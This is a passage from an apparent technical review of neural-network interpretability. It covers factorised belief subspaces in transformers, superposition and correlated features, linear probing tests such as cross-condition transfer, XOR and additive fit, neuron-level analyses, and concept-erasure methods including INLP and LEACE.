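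Each of the five processes should take up two dimensions, for a total of 10. The two Bloch Walks needed four each to reach 95% of the variance, and the actual total was 14. When the researchers pooled the vectors from all five analyses, the vectors took up 12 dimensions. Some of the excess may come from the embedding, where the four symbols of a Bloch Walk already take up three dimensions.

The comparison between 14 and 12 is mainly a test of linear independence. Shai and colleagues interpret the small gap as a sign that the subspaces are approximately orthogonal, but this reads too much into it, because dimensions add up whenever two subspaces have no direction in common, whatever the angle between them. For example, if two independent features of equal strength lie along lines with cosine 0.6, the stronger of their two joint components holds 80% of the variance, so they still count as two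 dimensions. They would count as one only if the cosine were 0.9 or more.

A second measure does test the angles. It uses the principal angles between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those already used. If σ₁ to σₖ are the cosines of these angles and k is the dimension of the smaller subspace, then

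overlap = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / k

The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Two planes that share a line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5.

Before training, the five subspaces overlapped substantially. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs, but only in the first two components of each process. Those two components were enough to reproduce most of the predicted shape of the beliefs. The fall from a much higher starting value is better evidence that training moved the subspaces apart than the low final value is, because two random planes in 120 dimensions also have an expected overlap of only about 0.017.

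In another experiment, the processes formed a chain, with the symbols of earlier processes changing the rules for later ones. The processes were therefore correlated but still conditionally independent given the tokens. About 10 dimensions again held 95% of the variance, which supports the prediction that correlated features stay separate when the tokens show both. The evidence is limited to the dimension count and a regression, because a vary-one analysis is impossible when changing one process affects the others.

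### Noise that links the factors

Shai and colleagues then used data for which a factorised representation is less accurate. They replaced each token with a random one with probability ε, which links the beliefs about the five processes, as described earlier for tense and language. They tested eight noise levels, from ε = 0 to 0.5. At every level, the vectors collapsed to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. They stayed close to the factorised form when ε was 0.05 or less, but with more noise they gradually spread into more dimensions as training continued, and the predictions became more accurate. Even at ε = 0.5, the distribution of variance at the end of training was closer to the factorised prediction than to the joint one.

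In the preprint, Shai and colleagues describe this as an inductive bias, a built-in preference for factorised solutions even when they make predictions worse. In another version of the abstract, they say only that the networks gradually expand to recover accuracy. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Separate beliefs about the five processes probably account for most of the achievable accuracy, with a smaller improvement from the links between the processes. A network that learns the most useful directions first would therefore pass through a factorised stage on its way to the joint form, even without a preference for factorising. The noiseless network also dropped below 10 dimensions before settling at 11, which suggests that it added directions in order of usefulness.

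Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single vector forward, also tended to factorise, though less sharply than the transformer. A simple recurrent network with 32 numbers in its vector matched the transformer, with 10 dimensions holding about 95% of the variance. With 64 numbers, it needed about 16 dimensions. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, needed more than 10 even with 32 numbers. All of these networks encoded the five beliefs linearly, and a recurrent network large enough for the joint form still came closer to the factorised one.

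### Looking for the same geometry in a language model

These networks are tiny, and their factors are far tidier than those of real text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for similar structure in Gemma-2-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. The method groups sparse autoencoder features whose directions lie in a common subspace, then fits a triangle or tetrahedron to the vectors each group produces. If the shape represents a belief, a vector's position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. On a small transformer trained on five merged processes with 432 tokens, the method recovered all five without labels, with an average R² of 0.61.

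In Gemma, 13 groups had a suitable shape. Five passed the prediction test, either near the corners or in the interior of the shape, and none of three random control groups did. One of the five also responded to steering, and its corners corresponded roughly to the first, second and third person. But this group passed the prediction test only near the corners, whereas a real mixture of beliefs should show most clearly in the interior. The other four were not tested with steering because an automatic judge could not reliably recognise what their corners meant. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. They concern the shape of individual beliefs, so even if they hold up, they don't show whether Gemma keeps beliefs about different things in separate subspaces.

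### Separate subspaces, shared attention heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tested whether separate parts of the network maintain orthogonal subspaces, using transformers trained on data of the same kind. Each factor needed its own update, and the vectors held the factors in orthogonal subspaces, but the attention heads did not have to divide up by factor. Some heads handled one factor alone, some worked together on one factor, and some contributed to several.

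This is possible because only the sum of the heads' contributions matters. Suppose the update to the belief about one factor must weight the evidence from the previous token by 0.4. One head might give that token 60% of its attention and write the factor at half strength, which contributes 0.3. Another might give it 20% of its attention, also at half strength, which contributes the remaining 0.1. The 0.4 can't be read from either head's attention pattern alone. The paper therefore defines effective subspace attention, which combines attention with what each head writes into a given factor's subspace. This quantity recovers the predicted update even when the individual heads look uninterpretable.

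Simplex had published a prediction of when two Mess3 processes would share a head. If a process moves to each other state with probability x, the relevance of evidence about its state is multiplied by λ = 1 − 3x at each step. A head that gathers this evidence should therefore give a token d steps back a weight proportional to λᵈ. Two processes with the same positive λ can share one head, while processes with λ values of 0.7 and 0.3 need two. For values of 0.7 and −0.3, Simplex predicted three heads. The second process needs two of them, one for even distances and one for odd, because its weights alternate in sign and attention weights cannot be negative.

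For opposite values of λ, the prediction is again two heads. One can gather evidence from even distances for both processes. The other can cover odd distances, adding the evidence for one process and subtracting it for the other. Simplex's example uses 0.7 and −0.7, but Mess3 cannot have a λ below −0.5 because x cannot exceed 0.5. Values of 0.4 and −0.4 would work. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that how the work is divided among heads depends on these decay rates, the number of heads and the course of training.

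Two factors can share an attention head without interfering. If the head's attention depends only on distance, it moves each factor through a fixed linear map, and changing one does not affect the other. If attention depends on content, changing one factor can alter which tokens the head attends to, and so what information it copies about the other. Switching off a shared head would disturb both factors in either case, so it is a poor test of whether their encodings are separate.

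Computations also seem to span several attention heads in models trained on ordinary text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a language model's attention weights into simpler components and found that most components of the query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend, had weight in every head. The paper calls this weak evidence, and the finding doesn't show whether the features involved have separate subspaces.

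### Overlap that helps

The five processes needed about 10 of the 120 available dimensions, so the network had more than enough. Prieto and colleagues studied a network with too few dimensions. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words, and recorded which ones occurred in each stretch of text as a list of ones and zeros. They trained an autoencoder to compress each list into a much shorter vector and then reconstruct it. The words are the known features, and their correlations come from real text.

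The autoencoder estimates whether word i is present by

estimate = ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not, wᵢ is the word's direction, the sum runs over all other words, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The usual account of superposition treats the sum as noise. Prieto and colleagues show that it can help when words that often occur together have overlapping directions.

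Suppose a word contributes 0.8 to its own estimate, two related words contribute 0.3 each, and the constant is −0.5. With all three words present, the estimate is 0.9, close to the correct value of 1. It is 0.3 when the word occurs alone and 0.1 when only the two related words occur. Overlap with the related words raises the estimate when the word is present, and the negative constant cancels most of their contribution when it is absent.

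The autoencoder explained over half the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames in ordinary text, but almost none when each word appeared alone. In 81% of test samples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the estimate for that word. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December", so a mention of December raised the estimate for Christmas. A text that mentioned all twelve months hardly affected that estimate because their contributions nearly cancelled.

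The overlap between words depended on the number of dimensions and on weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Weight decay favours overlap between related words because it reduces the sum of the squared weights. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length one makes that sum 10,000, while projecting the words onto the 800 directions in which they vary most reduces it to 800. Language models usually train with weight decay, but Shai and colleagues used none, so their experiments omitted one of the factors that make correlated features overlap.

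Overlap of this kind makes reading the features more accurate on ordinary text, but it also makes them less independent under intervention. In the numerical example, deleting one related word from the vector lowers the estimate for the target from 0.9 to 0.6, although the target has not changed. Effective interference, the measure that combines overlap with co-occurrence, would be high for such words whether their overlap helped or hurt.

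It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The autoencoder uses the same weights to write and read each word, which rules out the corrected readers described earlier, and it only has to reproduce its input. Its circles and clusters resemble those in language models, but Prieto and colleagues show that such shapes can also arise without any correlation. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. Its embeddings contained a map of the country, because the task requires coordinates. A circle of months in a language model could come from calculations with dates, from months occurring together in text, or from both.

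### The same output from different insides

Gradient descent found an orderly arrangement in all these experiments, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it did not. The paper studies networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which of 15 images should be parents of the next generation. Each picture comes from a small network that turns a pixel's position into a colour. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained another network with the same layout to draw the same picture, using gradient descent and starting from random weights. It reproduced the skull almost perfectly.

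The activity of any hidden neuron across all pixels is an image, so the researchers could compare the two networks by eye. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. The researchers also varied single weights in each network. In the bred network, varying some of the weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning.

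Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network computes one regularity, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that changing one part of the picture disturbs others. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary training for a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

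The researchers also tested whether the trained network would look orderly from other axes, as a rotated factorised code would. They examined its principal components and varied the weights along random directions, which does not depend on the choice of axes. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one did not. They found the same contrast in two other pictures and in networks with the more usual ReLU units. However, they judged by eye which changes were meaningful, and the test changes weights, which affect every pixel, while most work on token vectors changes the activity for a single input.

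The result conflicts less with the five-process experiments than it seems to. The skull network had to reproduce one picture and trained on every pixel of it, so a patchwork was enough. The five processes can produce about 10²¹ different eight-token sequences, too many for any network to store, so a network that predicts well has to reuse what it has learned about each process. The bred skull also had an unusual history, in which people selected pictures they found interesting and symmetry emerged long before the skull. According to Kumar and colleagues, this history probably matters more than evolution itself, because earlier networks that evolved toward a fixed target picture had more neurons and connections than the originals.

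Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is behavioural and much weaker. GPT-3, for example, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it used different procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer made this error. They point out that GPT-4 may have unified its arithmetic or may only have learned more special cases, and that its answers are not enough to tell which. For the same reason, GPT-3's error does not establish that its internal representations were fractured.

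Gradient descent can also produce more regular internal representations if the training objective rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's hidden activity, and rewarded the other network for making that activity easy to compress. On a butterfly image from Picbreeder, the reward made the hidden patterns follow the image's symmetry more closely, while the output stayed nearly identical. They also tested the reward on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, a task where networks typically fit the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay used both with and without the reward, the median run with the best version of the reward needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems.

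The speed-up suggests that a regular internal structure helps a network generalise, but a network can be easy to compress without keeping its features independent. Kumar and colleagues note that the most compact encoding of a skull might have no separate control for opening the jaw.

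## What probes show in trained models

For a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have to start from the vectors and check what a probe can read from them. How much a successful probe reveals depends on the test. The small model of tense (a) and language (b), x = a u + b v + c(ab) w, shows what each test can detect.

### Reading both features

In that model, probes along u and v read the tense and the language without error, no matter how large the interaction term is. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about the brain. Even if each of four experimental conditions produced a random pattern of firing rates, a linear decoder could separate any two from the other two, given enough neurons and little enough noise.

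A probe can also succeed by memorising. The vectors in LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe has 5,120 weights and can fit almost any labels on 2,400 training sentences. Accuracy on new sentences is better evidence, but the probe may have memorised words that also occur in the training sentences. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe predicts tense with 97% accuracy and the random labels with 95%, its accuracy on tense could come mostly from memorisation.

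Another check is to score the tense probe's answers as guesses about language. They should be no better than chance, but only if the data are balanced. If past tense and English have a correlation of 0.8, even a perfect tense probe's answers would match the language 90% of the time.

A probe can pass this check even when language affects its tense reading. Suppose tense has direction u = (1, 0), language has the overlapping direction v = (0.6, 0.8), and the two features don't interact. A probe along u is then perfect on tense and exactly at chance on language, yet language shifts every score by 0.6. Detecting the shift requires comparing the scores of English and French sentences.

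### Training in one language and testing in another

A harder test is to train the tense probe only on English and then use it on French. Bernardi and colleagues call accuracy on such a test cross-condition generalisation performance. Unlike ordinary accuracy on new examples, it is measured in conditions absent from the probe's training data.

As described earlier, the English-trained probe's signal on French sentences is (1 − c²)/(1 + c²) times as strong as on English ones. This ratio is also the cosine between the steps from present to past in the two languages. Bernardi and colleagues use a related measure, the parallelism score, which compares the directions of such steps.

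In one experiment, monkeys saw four images and had to hold or release a button after each. Two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules, so they seemed to know which set of rules applied. A decoder trained on rewarded images could be tested on unrewarded ones to see whether neurons encoded the rule set in a general way. In the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, decoders for several variables, including the rule set, worked in conditions they had not been trained on.

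Transfer accuracy is a coarse measure of the geometry. If the small model has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, then at c = 0.9 the English-trained probe still classifies 92% of French sentences correctly, even though the English and French tense steps are 84 degrees apart. This is because the probe's score on French sentences is weak but usually has the right sign.

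Transfer can also fail when the steps are parallel. With the overlapping directions and c = 0, the English-trained probe's threshold is too high for French, so it classifies every French sentence as present tense. Moving the threshold to the average French score corrects all the errors. A failed transfer test alone therefore doesn't establish an interaction, so it helps to report the cosine between the steps as well.

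### The exclusive-or test

Researchers can also look for the interaction term directly by training a probe for the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. A probe for the XOR of "past" and "English" has to separate past French and present English sentences from the other two kinds. In a factorised representation, the first two are opposite corners of a rectangle, so no flat boundary can separate them from the other two. The best flat boundary cuts off a single corner and gets 75% right, and a probe trained on balanced data usually scores nearer 50%. When c is above zero, reading along w gives c(ab), which is the XOR up to sign and scale.

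In 2024, a researcher who doubted that language models would encode such combinations ran this test on LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were statements about where cities are. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained "not". The researcher trained linear probes on the layer-14 vectors of the final full stop. One probe detected with almost perfect accuracy whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination the model has no obvious use for. Every other pair of features the researcher tried gave a similar result, including whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana".

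The result was puzzling because it seemed to imply that probes should rarely transfer. If a model encodes the XOR as strongly as the two features, then c = 1, and a probe trained on examples with one value of b does no better than chance on examples with the other. Yet when the researcher trained a truth probe on statements beginning with "Alice:", it worked well on those beginning with "Bob:".

A weak interaction explains both findings. With c = 0.3 and noise of 0.1, a reading along w is three standard deviations from the threshold, so an XOR probe is right 99.9% of the time. The cosine between the two tense steps is 0.83, and the English-trained probe makes almost no errors on French. The table gives results for other values of c with the same noise.

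| c | Cosine between the two tense steps | English-trained tense probe, accuracy on French | XOR probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 92% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 50% | 100% |

The XOR test detects weak interactions but can't distinguish moderate ones from strong ones. Transfer accuracy falls only when the interaction is very strong. In 2020, Bernardi and colleagues described the intermediate case as a distorted square, in which a linear decoder can separate every pairing of the four points and still generalise across conditions. They found both properties in the brain areas they recorded from.

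Other results from LLaMA-2-13B also suggest that most of these interactions were weak. The presence of "not" and of "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components of the vectors, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth component on. Truth and negation seem to interact more strongly, since probes for truth transferred much less well from plain statements to negated ones. That interaction is also easier to explain, because a negated statement about a city is true exactly when the plain one is false, so a model that tracks truth has to compute an XOR.

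### Where unneeded combinations could come from

A network might produce XORs by accident, because its many nonlinear units mix whatever passes through them. To test this, the researcher shuffled the numbers within each of LLaMA's weight matrices, repeated the experiment, and concluded that the XORs were not accidental. However, this comparison is informative only if the shuffled network still carries the names and the negation to the final full stop. Some probes on the shuffled network also scored below 50%, which shows that a small dataset can mislead. If India appears equally often in true and false statements overall, a training set with too many true statements about India leaves too many false ones for the test, and a probe that memorised "India" then does worse than chance.

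A more plausible explanation is that networks compute useful combinations, and XORs become readable as a by-product. A model has good reason to detect the first name Michael together with the surname Jordan. A unit that is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise has the output

(1 + a)(1 + b)/4 = (1 + a + b + ab)/4

which contains an interaction term. If the unit adds this output along a new direction, a linear probe can subtract the parts for a and b and read ab. For "Alice" and "not", no single useful combination comes to mind, but many units could each respond slightly to both, and a probe could add up their small contributions.

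Attention could have the same effect. If a head divides its attention between "Alice" and "not", it copies less from "Alice" when "not" is present. If several heads copy the name in different directions and "not" weakens them by different amounts, the direction that encodes the name changes slightly when the sentence is negated. Another proposed explanation is that early layers compute many combinations before it is clear which ones the model will need. The evidence from LLaMA-2-13B does not distinguish between these explanations.

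It is also unclear how general the result is. In a repeat of the test on a different model with product reviews, probes read the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy but never exceeded 75% on their XOR. A flat boundary can reach 75% even if the two features don't interact.

### How well a sum of parts fits

The XOR test and the cosine both miss some interactions. Suppose w points in the same direction as u, so that x = a(1 + cb)u + bv. At c = 0.5, the tense step is three times as long in English as in French but points the same way. The four points form a trapezium, so no linear probe can read the XOR. But an edit that subtracts the English tense step from past French would still move it three times as far as it should.

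A more general test is to fit the vectors as closely as possible with a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, and measure what remains. If every combination of values is equally common, the best part for a value is the average of all vectors with that value, minus the overall average. In the small model, these parts are exactly u for the past tense and v for English, and the remainder is the interaction term. The parts explain a share R² = 2/(2 + c²) of the variance, and the same formula holds for the trapezium.

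This share is 0.96 at c = 0.3 and 0.67 at c = 1, where the four points form a tetrahedron and the tense steps in the two languages are at right angles. Four random points would also score about 0.67 on average, because four points differ from one another along at most three directions and the two parts can always account for some of that variation. The share expected by chance falls as the number of values per feature grows, and is about 0.10 for two features with 20 values each. An R² therefore needs a random baseline for comparison.

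A theorem by Uselis and colleagues on recognising new combinations of features predicts that a model's vectors are sums of orthogonal parts. They measured how much of the variation a sum of separate parts explains (R²) in image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, using images that combine features such as shape, size, colour and position. The scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, so separate parts explained roughly half of the variation. Random baselines scored between 0.12 and 0.42, so the gap was sometimes small.

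The angles came closer to the prediction. Difference vectors had an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.55 for the same feature and 0.09 to 0.12 for different features. In an untrained encoder, the average across different features was 0.32, which is evidence that the near-orthogonality after training isn't just a result of the space being large. Four dimensions or fewer were enough to represent features with an order, such as size.

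Before fitting the parts, Uselis and colleagues projected the image vectors onto the space spanned by their probes' weights, to remove information about anything other than the chosen features. This step could hide interactions. In the small model, probes trained on all four kinds of sentence lie along u and v, so the projection removes w entirely and R² is 1 even for the tetrahedron. The measured scores therefore cover only interactions that affect the probes' outputs, and miss any in other directions.

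### Is three the same in digits, dots and fingers?

The images in those collections look alike apart from the features that vary. In *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh tested transfer between images with little in common. They asked whether the step from two to three is the same for handwritten digits, raised fingers, scattered dots and rendered spheres. They also studied nine other changes, such as clean to dirty and young to old, in 46 image encoders.

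Two photographs rarely differ in only one feature, so the researchers paired images within each group, matching each "two" with a "three" to minimize the total distance between their vectors. They averaged the differences between paired vectors to get a direction, then measured its cosine with the differences of pairs not used to compute it. These cosines exceeded a random baseline in 99.1% of tests within a group, but in only 52.2% of tests between groups. The researchers call this pattern fragmented linearity.

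The result depended strongly on the concept. The step from dog to horse carried over between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3% of tests, but the step from dry to wet carried over in 18.3%. This is possibly because dogs keep their shape in a sketch, while a wet street and a wet animal may have little visible in common.

The baseline is fairly easy to beat because it uses random pairs of images from all the groups together. A cosine can beat it and still be small, so the sizes of the cosines are more informative than the percentages. In a standard supervised model, individual steps between spheres had a cosine of 0.05 with the direction learned from dots and 0.46 with the direction learned from spheres. If the differences specific to individual pairs are unrelated to the dot direction, dividing 0.05 by 0.46 gives an estimate of the cosine between the two directions, about 0.1.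 The same calculation gives 0.4 for the CLIP model and 0.7 for SigLIP. Both learned from images with captions, which may use the word "three" for dots and spheres alike. In the small model, these three cosines correspond to c of about 0.9, 0.65 and 0.4.

Dots and spheres are an easy case because both show separate objects. The estimate for SigLIP is only about 0.26 between dots and handwritten digits. SigLIP therefore has a partly shared direction for the step from two to three, but most of each step is specific to the kind of image.

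Sonthalia and colleagues also tested each direction as a probe on the other groups of images. They reset the threshold for each new group using five images per class, which avoids the misplaced threshold described above. For the three changes they present in detail, the probes were more accurate in models whose directions were more consistent across groups. Models with clearer directions within a group generally had more consistent directions across groups. This correlation among 46 existing models does not establish whether clearer directions help a model form general ones.

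### Splitting one feature into two

The tests so far start with two features that a researcher has already named. A test can also start with a group of dimensions that seem to belong together and check whether they hold one feature or several. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They suggest that a feature for latitude and longitude might split into independent parts. A feature with a separate direction for each dog breed splits into parts that are never active together.

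The separability index measures how nearly a two-dimensional feature splits into two independent parts. It is the lowest mutual information between the feature's two coordinates, estimated over many rotations. Mutual information is the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other. For the square with corners at (±1, ±1), it is 0 bits when the axes are parallel to the sides, 1 bit after a rotation of 45 degrees, and 2 bits at any angle where no two corners share a coordinate. The index is therefore 0, so the square splits into tense and language.

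Adding an interaction of size c gives the square a third dimension, so the test is now whether any line is independent of the plane perpendicular to it. Without noise, the lowest mutual information is 0.81 bits for every c above zero. With noise of 0.1, it is at most 0.06 bits when c = 0.03. The index therefore measures the interaction's size relative to the noise more than its absolute size.

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped learned directions that had high cosine similarity to each other, rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time, and examined pairs of the rebuilt vectors' principal components. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle with a separability index of 0.95 bits. The months of the year and the years of the twentieth century also formed circles, and these three groups scored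 among the highest on the measures of irreducibility.

One proposal is that a token vector is a sum of many irreducible features, each in its own nearly orthogonal subspace. The search for these features isn't good evidence that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. It puts directions with high cosine similarity into the same group, so any groups it finds will be nearly orthogonal to each other.

The index also depends on the data. A two-dimensional Gaussian cloud always scores 0, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. If the original features are correlated, as height and foot length are, the independent coordinates may be only their sum and difference. A low score therefore shows that independent parts exist, but they may not be the features a researcher has in mind.

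### Meaning and spelling in one vector

A word's meaning and its spelling are a more familiar pair of features. Feucht and colleagues found that analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing work much better in Llama-2-7b after a transformation that brings out word meaning. An analogy tests transfer by applying a step measured on one pair of words to another pair. In the small model, adding the English tense step to present French gives a point closest to past French only when the English and French steps have a cosine above 0.5, that is, when c is below 0.58.

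The meaning version of the transformation is the sum of the matrices that determine what each of 80 attention heads reads and writes, where the heads are ones that copy word meanings from earlier in a text. The token version is the same sum for 80 heads that copy exact tokens. For capital cities, analogies in the meaning version were as accurate as the model's own answers to such questions after five examples. Changes of spelling, such as "quick" to "quickly", worked better in the token version.

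Each of these transformations uses all 4,096 dimensions to some extent, so none is a strict projection. Keeping only the 256 strongest directions of each did not reduce accuracy on the analogies. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by only about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale used for the five processes, so the vector has room to keep meaning and spelling almost entirely separate.

It is less certain whether the model stores meaning and spelling independently. Feucht and colleagues tested how well each version works for its own purpose, but a test of independence would also have to show that spelling can't be read from the meaning version. Noun plurals worked in both versions, probably because "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling. Verb plurals worked only in the token version. A noun's grammatical number may therefore belong to both subspaces, or the model may store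 it twice.

### What single neurons respond to

A probe can test any direction in a vector. Another approach is to study the neurons in the network's feed-forward blocks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe each neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. If a neuron responded to two unrelated features, its outputs for both would lie along the same line, and later layers would need other neurons to tell the features apart.

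For years, many researchers believed that single neurons very often respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic in this sense and gave the example of an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This was a reason to train sparse autoencoders instead of studying individual neurons.

Several studies from 2026 challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

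Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the vector instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

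This test covers only what a neuron adds at once, so a neuron that added "past tense" in some texts and "chess" in others would pass as long as it never added both to the same vector. Under Cammarata's count, the neuron would have two functions. Shone and Dunlap's measure is more relevant to interference within a single token's vector, because features that never occur together rarely interfere with each other.

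Researchers have also measured how many neurons matter for each token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons on each token raised one model's prediction loss by just 2.9%.

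*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models under the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If the neurons' output directions were random, twenty times as many neurons would cause about 4.5 times as much interference in a vector with the same number of dimensions. Larger models' vectors have more dimensions, which offsets some of this increase.

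Even if each neuron responds to only one thing, the features in the token vector may not be independent. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), and they all write to a vector of 4,096 numbers, so their output directions must overlap. A single neuron can also create an interaction between features. For example, a neuron that is active only for past-tense English is easy to describe, but its output contains the same ab term as the Michael Jordan unit.

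Even if each neuron has only one job, a feature may still be spread across several neurons. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can combine signals from many neurons, so some of the information about harm probably lies outside the selected ones.

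### Readable features that the model may not use

A probe can read a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a network encodes tense along a direction u, which later layers use, and also along a direction t, which they don't. A probe trained on these vectors relies on both. Reversing the part along either direction alone drops the probe's score to zero, but the model's output changes only when the part along u is reversed. The probe's accuracy on ordinary text therefore can't show which direction the model uses.

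Transfer, XOR and additive-fit tests show what can be read from a model's vectors, but not whether the model uses it. Tense along t could transfer perfectly between languages, with parallel steps and no interaction term, and still have no effect on the model's output. The XOR of "true" and "banana" might be readable but unused in LLaMA-2-13B, though no one has shown that the model ignores it. For the days of the week, Engels and colleagues tested use by changing the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models worked out which day comes a given number of days after another. They concluded that both models use the circle for this calculation.

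## Erasing or swapping one feature and checking the other

Erasure removes a feature from the vector while the model runs, and swapping replaces its value with the one from another input. Either edit can show whether the model uses the feature. To test independence, the researcher also checks whether a second feature stays the same.

### Removing a feature from the vector

Removing the direction that one linear probe uses to predict a feature rarely stops a newly trained probe from predicting it. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the removal. They train a linear probe for the feature, project all the vectors onto the probe's null space (the subspace perpendicular to its weights), and train a new probe on the projected vectors. They continue until new probes do no better than chance. For a feature with two values, each round of this method, called iterative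 null-space projection (INLP), removes one dimension.

INLP can destroy other features while removing one. In the earlier example with overlapping directions for tense and language, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the exact tense classifier has weights along r = (1, −0.75), perpendicular to v. Projecting out r leaves a single number, the position along v, which is b + 0.6a. A threshold on this number still classifies tense correctly for three of the four kinds of sentence. A second round removes this last dimension, which also erases the language.

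The problem is that a classifier's weights point along the direction that best predicts tense, while tense itself varies along u. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) instead project out the difference between the two classes' average vectors. In experiments on gender in word embeddings, one such projection hid the feature about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

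Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector, so erasure should aim to make these averages equal. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average vector. If all the averages are equal, some constant guess therefore does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier with small weights along the difference has a lower cross-entropy loss than any constant guess.

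Any linear map that sends the differences between class averages to zero therefore hides the feature from every linear classifier. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the map that does this with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. It first subtracts the overall average and whitens the vectors, which means rescaling the space until they vary equally in every direction. It then projects out the directions in which the whitened class averages differ. Finally, it undoes the whitening and adds the average back. For a feature with two values, the three steps combine into

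LEACE(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix and δ the difference between the two class averages.

The formula measures the feature with the vector Σ⁻¹δ but subtracts along δ. These usually point in different directions, which makes the projection oblique. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in a given subspace, but erasure only requires the map to send δ to zero, so LEACE can use whichever subspace keeps the change smallest. With independent tense and language, δ lies along u and Σ⁻¹δ along r, so LEACE leaves exactly b v, like the oblique projection in the earlier worked example. Its mean squared change is 1, compared with 1.36 for the orthogonal projection along u. The same map is optimal under every inner product.

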